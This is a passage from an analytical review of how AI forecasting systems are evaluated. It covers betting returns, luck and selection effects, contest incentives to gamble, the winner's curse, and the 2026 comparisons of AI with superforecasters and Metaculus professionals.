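If trading costs are smaller than the squared term, a forecaster who beats the price can expect a profit by using this rule to size bets. There is also a proof that essentially no other way of sizing bets guarantees this. In the example above, this rule puts almost all the money on the uncertain event and returns about 40%.

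The squared term also lets a forecaster profit without a better Brier score than the price. Suppose the price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast's expected Brier score is 0.33 and the price's is 0.25, so the edge is −0.08. Adding the squared difference between forecast and price, 0.16, gives an expected profit of 0.08. The forecaster profits because it correctly put the chance above 50%, even though 90% was much too high.

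Gu and colleagues tested this on 94,453 archived forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. They used real bid and ask prices and assumed that the bets wouldn't move them. The letters stand for different prompts.

| Model | Return due to edge | Return due to disagreement | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
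| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0% | +64.8% | −0.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4% | +45.6% | −6.8% |

Five of the 18 beat the market's score, and ten made money. GPT-5.5 (B) is the clearest example of one that made money without beating the market's score. The 95% confidence interval for its return is 2.3% to 33.3%.

The same forecasts can produce very different returns under different betting rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro (B)'s forecasts made 38.9% with the bet sizes above and about 9% with equal stakes. They lost everything under the Kelly criterion, which treats every forecast as the true probability and reinvests the winnings. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also kept the forecaster fixed and found that changing which bets were placed, their size and the limits on risk improved trading results, although its sample was modest. A return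 therefore depends on both the forecaster and the betting rule, so comparing forecasters by their returns requires using the same rule for all of them.

### How a betting record can mislead

Long shots are the easiest way to produce an impressive return by luck. Suppose someone places 20 one-dollar bets on contracts that cost 5 cents, each with a true chance of exactly 5%. A winning bet pays $20, so two wins double the money. The chance of at least two wins is

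1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 26%

The bettor loses everything 36% of the time, but people seldom publish those records. The University of Chicago illustrated Prophet Arena with a bet of this type, in which o3-mini gave Toronto FC a 30% chance against the market's 11% and earned nine times its stake when the team won. Even if the market's 11% was right, such a bet would win about one time in nine. In the archive that Gu and colleagues studied, returns on the most extreme disagreements ranged from −58% to +198% across groups of models, and some of those figures came from very few bets.

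A trader can also appear skilled by choosing which bets to count. A trader with no edge who makes up to ten even-money bets, and stops as soon as the total is positive, finishes with a profit 75% of the time. In the other 25% of cases, the trader loses enough on average to cancel those gains. Naming the markets, the stakes and the closing date in advance prevents this.

Simulations can also let a program buy at prices that nobody was still offering. A backtest that bet at the price ForecastBench shows would profit from ten days of news that the price doesn't reflect. Gu and colleagues describe a simulated bet on January rainfall in Dallas that returned 1,900%. The contract for more than three inches cost more than the one for more than two, even though it couldn't be more likely to pay out. They attribute this to thin trading or slow updates. A real buyer might have found few contracts at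 that price. When they let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi with $200 of real money, only 236 of its 396 orders were filled.

That live test lasted 26 days in April and May 2026 and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. Two of the 129 markets, on the US petroleum reserve and on presidential executive orders, produced 40% of the profit. In both, the model's forecasts used a detail about dates that the price didn't seem to reflect, so the gains don't look like pure luck. But a month of trading is too short to show how often this would happen again.

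Fees came to $26.31, or about one cent per contract. A simulation that leaves them out will show a profit for a forecaster whose advantage is half a cent per contract. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) replayed past Kalshi order books with fees included and found that trading often without a good reason can lose money through costs alone. *Prediction Arena* (2026) avoids simulating costs by giving models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket.

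Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another's of beating the stock market by 25%. We don't hear from the founders whose programs lost money, so either result could be luck, but luck explains the second more easily. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, so if the account is complete, we would expect it to take tens of thousands of attempts for one to succeed by luck. Beating the market by 25% through luck would take far fewer.

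Even a real advantage may not come from better probabilities. Astral Codex Ten points out that a program can check hundreds of markets a week and exploit small mispricings before people do. The founder didn't expect to repeat the return, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar programs had begun to compete for the rest. The return therefore depended on how many mispricings there were on Kalshi that year, which a forecaster doesn't control.

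## Ranking entrants and picking a winner

Many readers of a leaderboard look only at who came first. Competing for first place changes which forecasts are best to submit and gives luck more influence over the result.

### Why an honest forecaster can lose

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the best average score, but someone who only wants to finish first doesn't need a good average. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast one event with a true chance of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice never wins, even though her forecast is exactly right. If she says 100% instead, she wins half the time.

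The incentive to misreport weakens as a contest gets longer, provided the questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest of ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times. Some skilled forecasters changed whichever of their forecasts was closest to 50% to either 0 or 100% at random, and they reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. On a true toss-up, that change improves the average Brier score over ten questions by 0.025 half the time and worsens it by 0.075 the other half. Over 200 questions, the possible gain is only about 0.001, which will seldom decide who wins.

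In a separate simulation with five numeric questions and 30 opponents, a forecaster who knew the true odds finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two forecasts.

### One hidden coin behind many questions

Longer contests don't help if the questions share a cause. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which somebody flips a fair coin before the contest. If it lands heads, every event has a 2/3 chance of happening, and if tails, a 1/3 chance. The forecasters don't see the result, so the honest forecast for each event is 50%. The table shows the expected log score per event (higher is better).

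| Forecast for every event | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (bets on heads) | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 (bets on tails) | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but expects to come second whichever way the coin lands. The honest forecaster finishes first only if between 41.5% and 58.5% of the events happen. The chance of that is 14% with ten events, about 4% with 100 and less than 1% with 250, so adding questions makes a gambler more likely to win.

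The 2024 US presidential election could have served as the coin for questions about 2025 policy, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments. Suppose each policy had an 80% chance under one candidate and 20% under the other, and the election was a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25 on these questions. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win says 80%, and expects 0.16 if that candidate wins and 0.52 otherwise. If a fifth of the questions depend on the election, the gambler's overall score improves by 0.018 or worsens by 0.054. Paleka and colleagues add that a gambler could also bet on the candidate whose victory would make the other questions easier to predict.

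### People who forecast to win

Some contest winners have described doing this. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) reported on a contest in which 508 people forecast 71 yes-or-no questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, said he chose his forecasts to maximise his chance of winning. He thought other entrants were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave higher forecasts on those questions than he would have given each one alone, reasoning that "last place was no worse than second". He said his forecasts would probably have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded.

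Kupyn also looked for outcomes that few others would predict, because he would have to share the credit for a popular guess. Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, likewise admitted to being deliberately overconfident. The entry form had told people that dishonest predictions would give them no advantage.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a more elaborate case from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Andrew Landgraf won its 2017 contest on the US college basketball tournament. He modelled each team's chance of winning each game and what his competitors would probably submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

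These accounts show that capable forecasters recognise the incentive to gamble and act on it. They don't show that gambling was the main reason any of them did well. Kupyn's judgement about the invasion was good, and Astral Codex Ten credited him with both skill and luck.

Prizes for more than one place can still reward gambling. Under Metaculus's formula, which squares total Peer scores, an entrant who always totals 1,000 points earns a million prize shares. A gambler with equal chances of totaling zero or 1,800 averages only 900 points but 1.62 million shares.

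### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can always make honesty the single best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add chance:

1. After a question resolves, give each entrant a score of 1 minus their Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. Calculate each entrant's chance of winning a point, where n is the number of entrants: chance = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.
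3. Draw one entrant at random, using those chances, and award that entrant the point.
4. Repeat this for every question. The entrant with the most points wins the prize.

Entrants can't affect the others' average score, so they can improve their chance in step 2 only by improving their own expected Brier score, which means forecasting honestly. When Alice competes against Bob's 90% and Charlie's 10% on a fair coin toss, the lottery reverses her incentive, making an honest 50% her best forecast.

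| Alice's forecast | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0% | 38.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 30.3% |

Step 4 gives entrants an incentive to forecast honestly only if they consider the questions independent, so that learning the outcome of one, or how others forecast it, wouldn't change their forecasts on the rest. Questions that depend on the same election violate this assumption. Witkowski and colleagues have another version that works however the questions are related, which averages each entrant's chances of winning over all the questions and then draws one winner. But with n entrants, even a perfect forecaster then wins with a probability of at most 2/n, or 4% if there are 50 entrants.

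The version with a draw for every question eventually picks the best forecaster, but it needs far too many questions. Suppose one of 50 entrants has a Brier score 0.017 better than everyone else's. Over 500 questions, that entrant expects to win 10.2 points and each rival expects 10.0, with a standard deviation of about three points, so the winner would be nearly random. Frongillo and colleagues showed that with n entrants, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n, whereas it grows only with log n when forecasters are honest and the best score wins.

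They proposed a compromise in which the winner is drawn with probability proportional to e^(η × total score). A small η makes the draw more random but leaves entrants little to gain from exaggerating. They may still shade their forecasts slightly, but the number of questions needed again grows only with log n. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) extended the guarantee to events that are each strongly correlated with up to b others. The number of events required then grows with b², so blocks of ten need about 100 times as many. No number of events is enough if they all depend on the same coin flip.

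A lottery can help a contest that awards money, but it helps a public benchmark less. An AI company mostly wants to say that its system came first, and if its system has the highest published score, it can say so whoever wins the draw. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous when reputation matters more than the prize, but anonymity would defeat part of a benchmark's purpose, which is to show people which systems are best.

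### Luck without a strategist

Because of the winner's curse, the entrant in first place usually looks better than it is, even if everyone forecasts honestly. Suppose all the entries are equally skilled and each is scored on 400 independent questions. If an entry's Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, its average score has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are also normally distributed and independent between entries, the best entry's expected advantage from luck depends only on the number of entries.

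| Equally skilled entries | How much better the best one looks than it is, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 0.030 |

In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.103 for the best AI systems. If fifty equally skilled systems each had a true score of 0.108, the best observed score among them would, on average, match the superforecasters' score.

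The errors of real entries are correlated, because entrants answer many of the same questions and often use the same models. If the correlation is 0.75, the expected advantage for the best of 50 entries falls from 0.022 to 0.011, which is still about two-thirds of the gap.

A confidence interval calculated in the usual way doesn't account for singling out an entrant after seeing the scores. Metaculus's interval for GreeneiBot2's average Peer score, for instance, would be appropriate if someone had chosen the bot in advance, but it is too favorable when people are discussing the bot because it came first out of 173.

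Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that five of the top 15 entrants from the 2022 contest took part again the next year. The top 15 had all placed in the top 3% in 2022, but the five who returned placed in the 88th percentile on average. Astral Codex Ten concluded that most winners have about 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their ranking to luck. Five volunteers are a small sample, but the winner's curse predicts a fall of this kind. Some people do repeat their success, such as Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, who came seventh in 2022 and was beaten by only four of 4,215 entries in 2023. That year, though, he chose the version of the contest that let him consult other forecasts.

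### Several entries from one team

If a developer submits ten equally good variants of a system and their errors are independent, the top scorer will look 0.015 better than it is, on average. Variants of one system usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the advantage, but a developer can deliberately make them differ. In the hidden-coin contest, a team with one entry betting on heads and another on tails would beat the honest forecaster in about 96% of 100-event contests.

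Metaculus's rules for its bot tournament allow only one bot per person or team, and its general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once. ForecastBench allows multiple entries from the same team, and in July 2026 Torchcast held the top three places on its leaderboard for dataset questions. Outside teams apply by email and can keep their code private. A limit on entries per round would help, but a developer could still try new variants in later rounds and publicise whichever did best.

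Anonymous entries make this harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether red-lizard, blue-turtle and green-plant on ForecastBench come from three developers or one. A developer could also enter several systems anonymously, wait for the scores and claim only the best. Organisers can prevent most of this without publishing names by requiring each team to register privately, label all its entries with one code, and declare its main entry before the round starts. The leaderboard can then rank the main entries and list the others separately.

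Limiting each team to one entry makes the contest fairer, but it doesn't remove the winner's curse, because a field of 200 teams still has 200 chances for an entry to score well by luck.

### Whether AI systems gamble

There is no direct evidence that AI forecasters gamble on shared causes as Kupyn did. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do, and point out that language models often answer related questions inconsistently, which would make it hard for them to bet on one hidden outcome throughout a test.

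Picking the top scorer can reward a lucky bet even if nobody meant to gamble. Suppose a developer tries 100 prompts, and one happens to make the model forecast as if a particular candidate will win an election. If that candidate does win, the prompt scores well on dozens of questions that depend on the result, and the developer keeps it. The same thing can happen among companies, because people pay attention to the system that ranked first and forget those that made the opposite bet.

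An evaluator can look for such bets by asking each system for the probability of the shared event and for its forecasts on the other questions under each outcome. A system that gives a candidate a 50% chance, but forecasts every policy question as if that candidate had won, is gambling or inconsistent. A system that gives the candidate a 99% chance will pass this check, and the evaluator can detect its overconfidence only after seeing the results of several elections or similar events.

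### Testing the winner again

When an evaluator tests many entries, some will pass by chance. Metaculus illustrates this with 100 fair coins tossed five times each, of which about three will land heads every time. The simplest correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of entries. With 50 entries, the p-value must then be below 0.001, which requires a lead of about 3.3 standard errors, or 0.033 Brier points in the example above. That is nearly twice the gap reported in March 2026, so a correction this strict will also miss real improvements. Dominus applied a less strict correction to 527 ForecastBench entries.

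These corrections help an evaluator decide whether a lead is real, but not how large it is. To estimate its size, the evaluator can move each score towards the average. If the entries' scores have a standard deviation of 0.014 and each has a standard error of 0.01, about half of the variance is luck, so the best estimate of the winner's true lead over the average entry is about half of its observed lead.

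Testing the winner in a fresh round gives better evidence. The developer freezes the system, and the evaluator tests it on new questions that played no part in choosing it. The winner's curse doesn't affect the new score, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of entries the system beat. But the evaluator does need enough questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.017, the evaluator needs a standard error of about 0.006, which takes nearly three times as many questions as a standard error of 0.01.

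The fresh questions should also come from a different period. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods and stress that both the forecast dates and the outcome dates must differ. Otherwise, the same unresolved election could affect the results in every period. If the hidden-coin contest ran four times, with a new coin each time and many events per coin, a gambler would have to guess all four coins correctly to beat the honest forecaster's average. The chance of that is 1 in 16. But among 50 gamblers guessing independently, at least one would succeed 96% of the time, so the winner of a large contest should still be tested on a fresh round.

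### Correlated questions in significance tests

A standard significance test can make a lucky gambler look like a better forecaster. Suppose the hidden coin lands heads and an evaluator compares the gambler, who said 2/3, with the honest forecaster over 250 events. The gambler will lead by about 0.057 in log score per event. A test that treats the events as independent would typically give a p-value of about 0.006, even though gambling worsens the average score.

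The outcomes of any two events in this contest have a correlation of 1/9. The 250 events are therefore equivalent to about nine independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size, and the standard error is really about 0.117, twice the gambler's lead. Adding events would never raise the effective sample size above nine. The evaluator can't detect this correlation from the results of a single contest, because every event depends on the same coin, and has to spot the shared cause by reading the questions.

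In 2024, Metaculus proposed giving related questions less weight, both in the scores and in the significance test. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a quantity will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each one gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1)

Three such questions count as 1.5 independent ones, and 64 questions about which team will win a tournament count as about six. Metaculus gives the second version of a repeated question a weight of 1/2 and the third a weight of 1/3.

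These weights changed the interim rankings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three of its bad forecasts were about geomagnetic storms and now counted together as 1.5 questions. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these changes as a sign of how noisy the rankings still were.

The formula is a rough guide, as Metaculus acknowledges. It implies a correlation of 0.5 within a group of three and about 0.16 within a group of 64, whatever the questions are about. Organisers have to decide which questions belong together, so they should assign the weights before seeing any forecasts. In a varied test, the weights reduce the influence of any one group of related questions. But if every question depends on the same event and has the same weight, the weights can't change the ranking by average score. They still widen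 the confidence intervals, because the questions are counted as fewer independent ones.

### Choosing the team before the comparison

Metaculus used different questions to choose the best bots and to compare them with its professional forecasters. Under its 2024 method, it would first rank the bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered. From the top ten, it would pick the team of bots whose median forecast was most accurate on those same questions. It would then compare that team with the professionals once, on questions that both had answered. Because this single comparison was planned in advance, it needs no correction for the number of bots.

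For that comparison, Metaculus chose a weighted t-test after checking it against bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions. The methods gave similar results for bots with many answers. But for a bot whose answers counted as only five independent questions, bootstrapping gave a 95% interval of −4 to 10 for its average score against the professionals, while the t-test gave −115 to 130. Bootstrapping can't account for bad results that haven't occurred yet, so it makes a short lucky record look reliable.

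Luck can still affect this method's results, because both sets of questions came from the same three months. If an unexpected event affected many questions in both sets, bots that happened to bet on it would be more likely to make the team and then to do well against the professionals. Testing the chosen team in the following quarter would remove most of that advantage.

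## Comparing AI systems with human forecasters

An AI forecaster can look outstanding or mediocre depending on which people it is compared with. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered a simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the bot placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%, but nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, it also placed 33rd, in the bottom half.

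### Choosing the humans

ForecastBench's scores also show that whether a language model is close to human level depends on which humans it is compared with. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. An untuned model therefore scores close to ordinary people but far below superforecasters.

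The three main comparisons of AI with humans differ in more than the people they use.

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Superforecasters | Ten professionals with strong records on Metaculus | Anyone who enters |
| Working together | Largely alone | They see one another's forecasts and can comment | Individual entrants |
| Human score | Median forecast | Team forecast, plus individual ranks | Individual ranks |
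| Date of human forecasts | July 2024 | Same season as the bots | Same season as the bots |
| Questions | Different from those that current AI systems answer | The same | The same, but entrants can skip some |

The score of 68.9 is for the superforecasters' median forecast, which is the middle answer from the group on each question. Harford describes it as the typical superforecaster's score, but a median usually beats a typical member of the group because individual errors partly cancel. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and three people say 60%, 80% and 95%. Their expected Brier scores average 0.181, while the median forecast's is 0.160. That difference is about as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best model in October 2025.

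A reader of the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues complained that it was unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a crowd. The complaint was reasonable for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. It applies less to Cassi, the leading AI system in July 2026, because Cassi also combines forecasts from several models.

### The July 2026 parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters' median forecast still led the main leaderboard, but several AI systems trailed it by margins small enough to be luck. For one of them, Cassi, the institute reported a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would put Cassi at least that far behind 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for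 two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before, though one anonymous entry did so too. The Forecasting Research Institute considered this significant because AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and language models may have an advantage on those. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates.

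The institute attached substantial caveats to its comparison. It had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on "a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". The results could also change as more questions resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped considerably, and the institute said the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

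The extrapolation comes from the difficulty adjustment, which has to link human forecasts from 2024 to AI forecasts on later questions. The new round of human forecasts planned for autumn 2026 would make the time between the two much shorter. In October, Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering these forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

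Good Judgment replied that the institute had compared improving AI systems with "a frozen human baseline". The superforecasters of July 2024 had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally essential to their work. Good Judgment cited randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

The point about teams is strong, because a median captures some of the benefit of having many forecasters but doesn't let them share facts that only one of them knew. The point about updating is weaker as a complaint about fairness, since AI entrants also submit one set of forecasts per round. It matters more to a client deciding whom to hire, because the client would receive the updates.

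Human forecasters may also have improved since 2024 by using AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their analysis. A new superforecaster round would then compare AI with AI-assisted humans, which is useful but different from the 2024 comparison. Organisers should record which tools the humans used.

Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how AI systems compare with human forecasters. It says it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small. As an example of human judgement, it cites superforecasters' response to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Futures traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed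 their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. That is plausible for a system that copies prices, but the example is a single episode, chosen afterwards, with no AI forecast for comparison.

Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots in every competition "by a large margin". That was true of the results published up to then. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the margin had almost disappeared.

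### FutureEval's shared questions

FutureEval can compare bots with professionals without adjusting for difficulty, because both answer the same questions in the same week. For the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from those it was about to give the bots, and 99 of the drawn questions counted. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it in the comments, while the bots answered during the last hour and a half. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed, so both sides could use news up to that point.

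Metaculus then combined each side into a team, using the median forecast on yes-or-no questions and an average of the probability curves on numeric ones. On each question,

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the score is about −15.

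Metaculus still picks the bot team using only questions the professionals did not answer, but since early 2025 it has taken the ten bots with the highest total Peer scores on those questions. Under this rule, Cassi missed the team in spring 2026 despite coming sixth on the full leaderboard, while a bot called laertes made the team even though it was outside the overall top ten.

Wilson gives the bot team's scores for all six comparisons, and Metaculus gives confidence intervals for the first five. The summer interval below follows from the published p-value. The last column, calculated from the width of each interval, gives the true gap that the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

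| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 15 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 14 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 15 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 12 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 9 |

The first four scores show no improvement, even though AI models were improving quickly. Metaculus noted that the intervals were wide enough for the true gap to have been 15 points throughout. The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too big for the width of the intervals to explain.

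The narrower interval in spring 2026 is also evidence that the two teams' forecasts had become much more similar. The number of shared questions hardly changed, from 93 in the second quarter of 2025 to 99 in spring 2026, but the standard deviation of the head-to-head score fell from about 42 points per question to about 18.

### Top bots, all bots and individual professionals

In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. That score corresponds to the bots giving 62% to an outcome the professionals gave 70%. Near-parity therefore holds only for the best bots, and an ordinary bot is unlikely to match a team of professionals.

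The result also shows that adding forecasters doesn't always improve a team. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Scores then fell as teams grew, levelling off at around 50 bots. Taking the median cancels errors that point in different directions, but not a mistake that most of the bots share.

The professionals' lead is larger when forecasters are compared individually than when they are compared as teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot on the shared questions. In summer, according to Wilson, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. This is probably partly because the professionals could see one another's forecasts, so each one's score already included some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots got that benefit only when Metaculus combined their forecasts.

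Counting wins is a poor measure of accuracy because it ignores the size of each win. On events with a 90% chance, someone who says 97% beats someone who says 90% nine times out of ten, but has a worse average log score. In spring, the professionals beat the bot team on 64% of the questions. A split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time if the teams were equally likely to win each question. The professionals' average lead was still tiny, because the bots' wins were often larger than theirs.

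The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these small samples. Still, the bots did best on numeric questions, where some developers had already found a way to raise their scores by exploiting the answer format.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A test may find no significant difference because two forecasters are equally good or because there was too little data to detect a difference. In the fourth quarter of 2024, for example, the bots trailed the professionals by 8.9 points, but the confidence interval just included zero, so the difference was not significant. The professionals won clearly in the next two seasons, so it would have been wrong to conclude at the end of 2024 that the bots had reached parity.

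Metaculus says the spring 2026 result "should not be confused with a tie". The interval was consistent with a professional lead of up to 4.87 points. Professionals would lead by that much if they gave the actual outcome a 70% probability when the bots gave it about 67%.

The summer score was closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal because its interval is wider. A true lead of six points for the professionals would fit the summer data but not the spring data. The summer p-value of 0.935 can wrongly seem to be much stronger evidence of equality than the 0.247 reported for spring. A p-value is not the probability that the teams are equal, and the spring figure came from a one-sided test, for which the equivalent two-sided figure is 0.49.

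To show that two forecasters are practically equal, an evaluator can use an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing any scores, choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the actual gap.
3. Conclude that the two are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the chosen limits.

If Metaculus had set the limit at five points, the bots would have passed in spring, when the 90% interval ran from about −4.3 to 1.8. They would have narrowly failed in summer, despite the better score, because the interval ran from about −5.5 to 5. With a limit of three points, they would have failed both times. Averaging the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This treats the two bot teams as equally good. Any remaining lead for the professionals is therefore probably small, but these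 results can't show that it is zero.

ForecastBench's comparison is less precise. Dominus tested whether Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market on market questions, and the p-values imply a standard error of 0.007 to 0.008 for each. Because they answered different questions, their errors don't cancel, and the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters has a standard error of about 0.010. Cassi led by 0.005 in August, so the 95% interval runs from 0.016 behind the superforecasters to 0.025 ahead.

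The superforecasters led the market by only 0.017, so the comparison can barely distinguish a system that equals the superforecasters from one that equals the market. Confirming a true lead of 0.005 would take more than 30 times as many questions on each side, or about 2,000 for the superforecasters instead of 57.

This uncertainty carries over to the overall score, half of which comes from market questions. Those questions alone add about 1.7 index points of uncertainty to any comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters, and luck on the dataset questions adds more, so the difference between 68.9 and 68.8 is almost meaningless.

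### The Metaculus Cups

Metaculus Cups rank AI systems and humans on one leaderboard, and the best AI systems have climbed quickly. Press coverage from September 2025, reposted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), reported that the top bot came 25th in the Cup that ended in June. In the next Cup, a system from the company Mantic ranked eighth of 549 and was the first bot to reach the top ten. Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons of AI with humans, advised caution because the contest had only 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs.

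In the spring 2026 Cup, a system from the company Preseen finished third, behind two humans. On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, published the top five.

| Rank on 20 August 2026 | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (AI) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
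| 4 | cassi (AI) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (AI) | 533 |

The order within the top five is mostly noise. The spring 2026 Cup had about 50 questions, and only 128 points separated first place from fifth. If scores vary as much in the Cups as they did for the winner of the spring bot tournament, a total over 50 questions has a standard error of more than 200 points. De Neufville compares the Cups to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI systems are as good as human forecasters.

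The trend is more convincing than any single result. Luck could put one bot near the top of one contest, but it doesn't explain well why the best bot's rank rose from 25th to eighth and then third, or why several bots were then near the top together. More bots entering would also produce some of that rise, because the top scorer in a larger group has probably had more luck. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so its final standings will add another result.

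### Which questions parity covers

The best AI systems are now at or near the level of the best human forecasters on the kinds of question used in these contests, which are mostly about public events that resolve within months. ForecastBench and FutureEval both support this conclusion, though they have different weaknesses. ForecastBench's human forecasts are old and came from people working alone. The strongest of Good Judgment's objections don't apply to FutureEval, because its human forecasts are recent and its professionals could discuss the questions. Neither establishes that AI is ahead. Alexander believes that AI now equals or beats top humans on such questions, and cites the parity finding and a September 2026 article in The Economist on the Metaculus Cup. He estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

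Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person, and they were working on a benchmark to find out.

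Equal scores can also hide errors that humans and AI share. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated how fast AI would progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. A benchmark that compared AI only with those humans would have scored them as equal on that question, even though both were wrong.

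## Testing which measures track forecasting skill

A measure that tracks skill should rank forecasters in much the same order when they answer new questions. It should recover their ability in a simulation that sets it in advance, and predict how they do on other benchmarks and kinds of question. It shouldn't improve when a forecaster copies prices, skips questions or gambles. Most of the evidence consists of rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

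### Repeating the ranking on new questions

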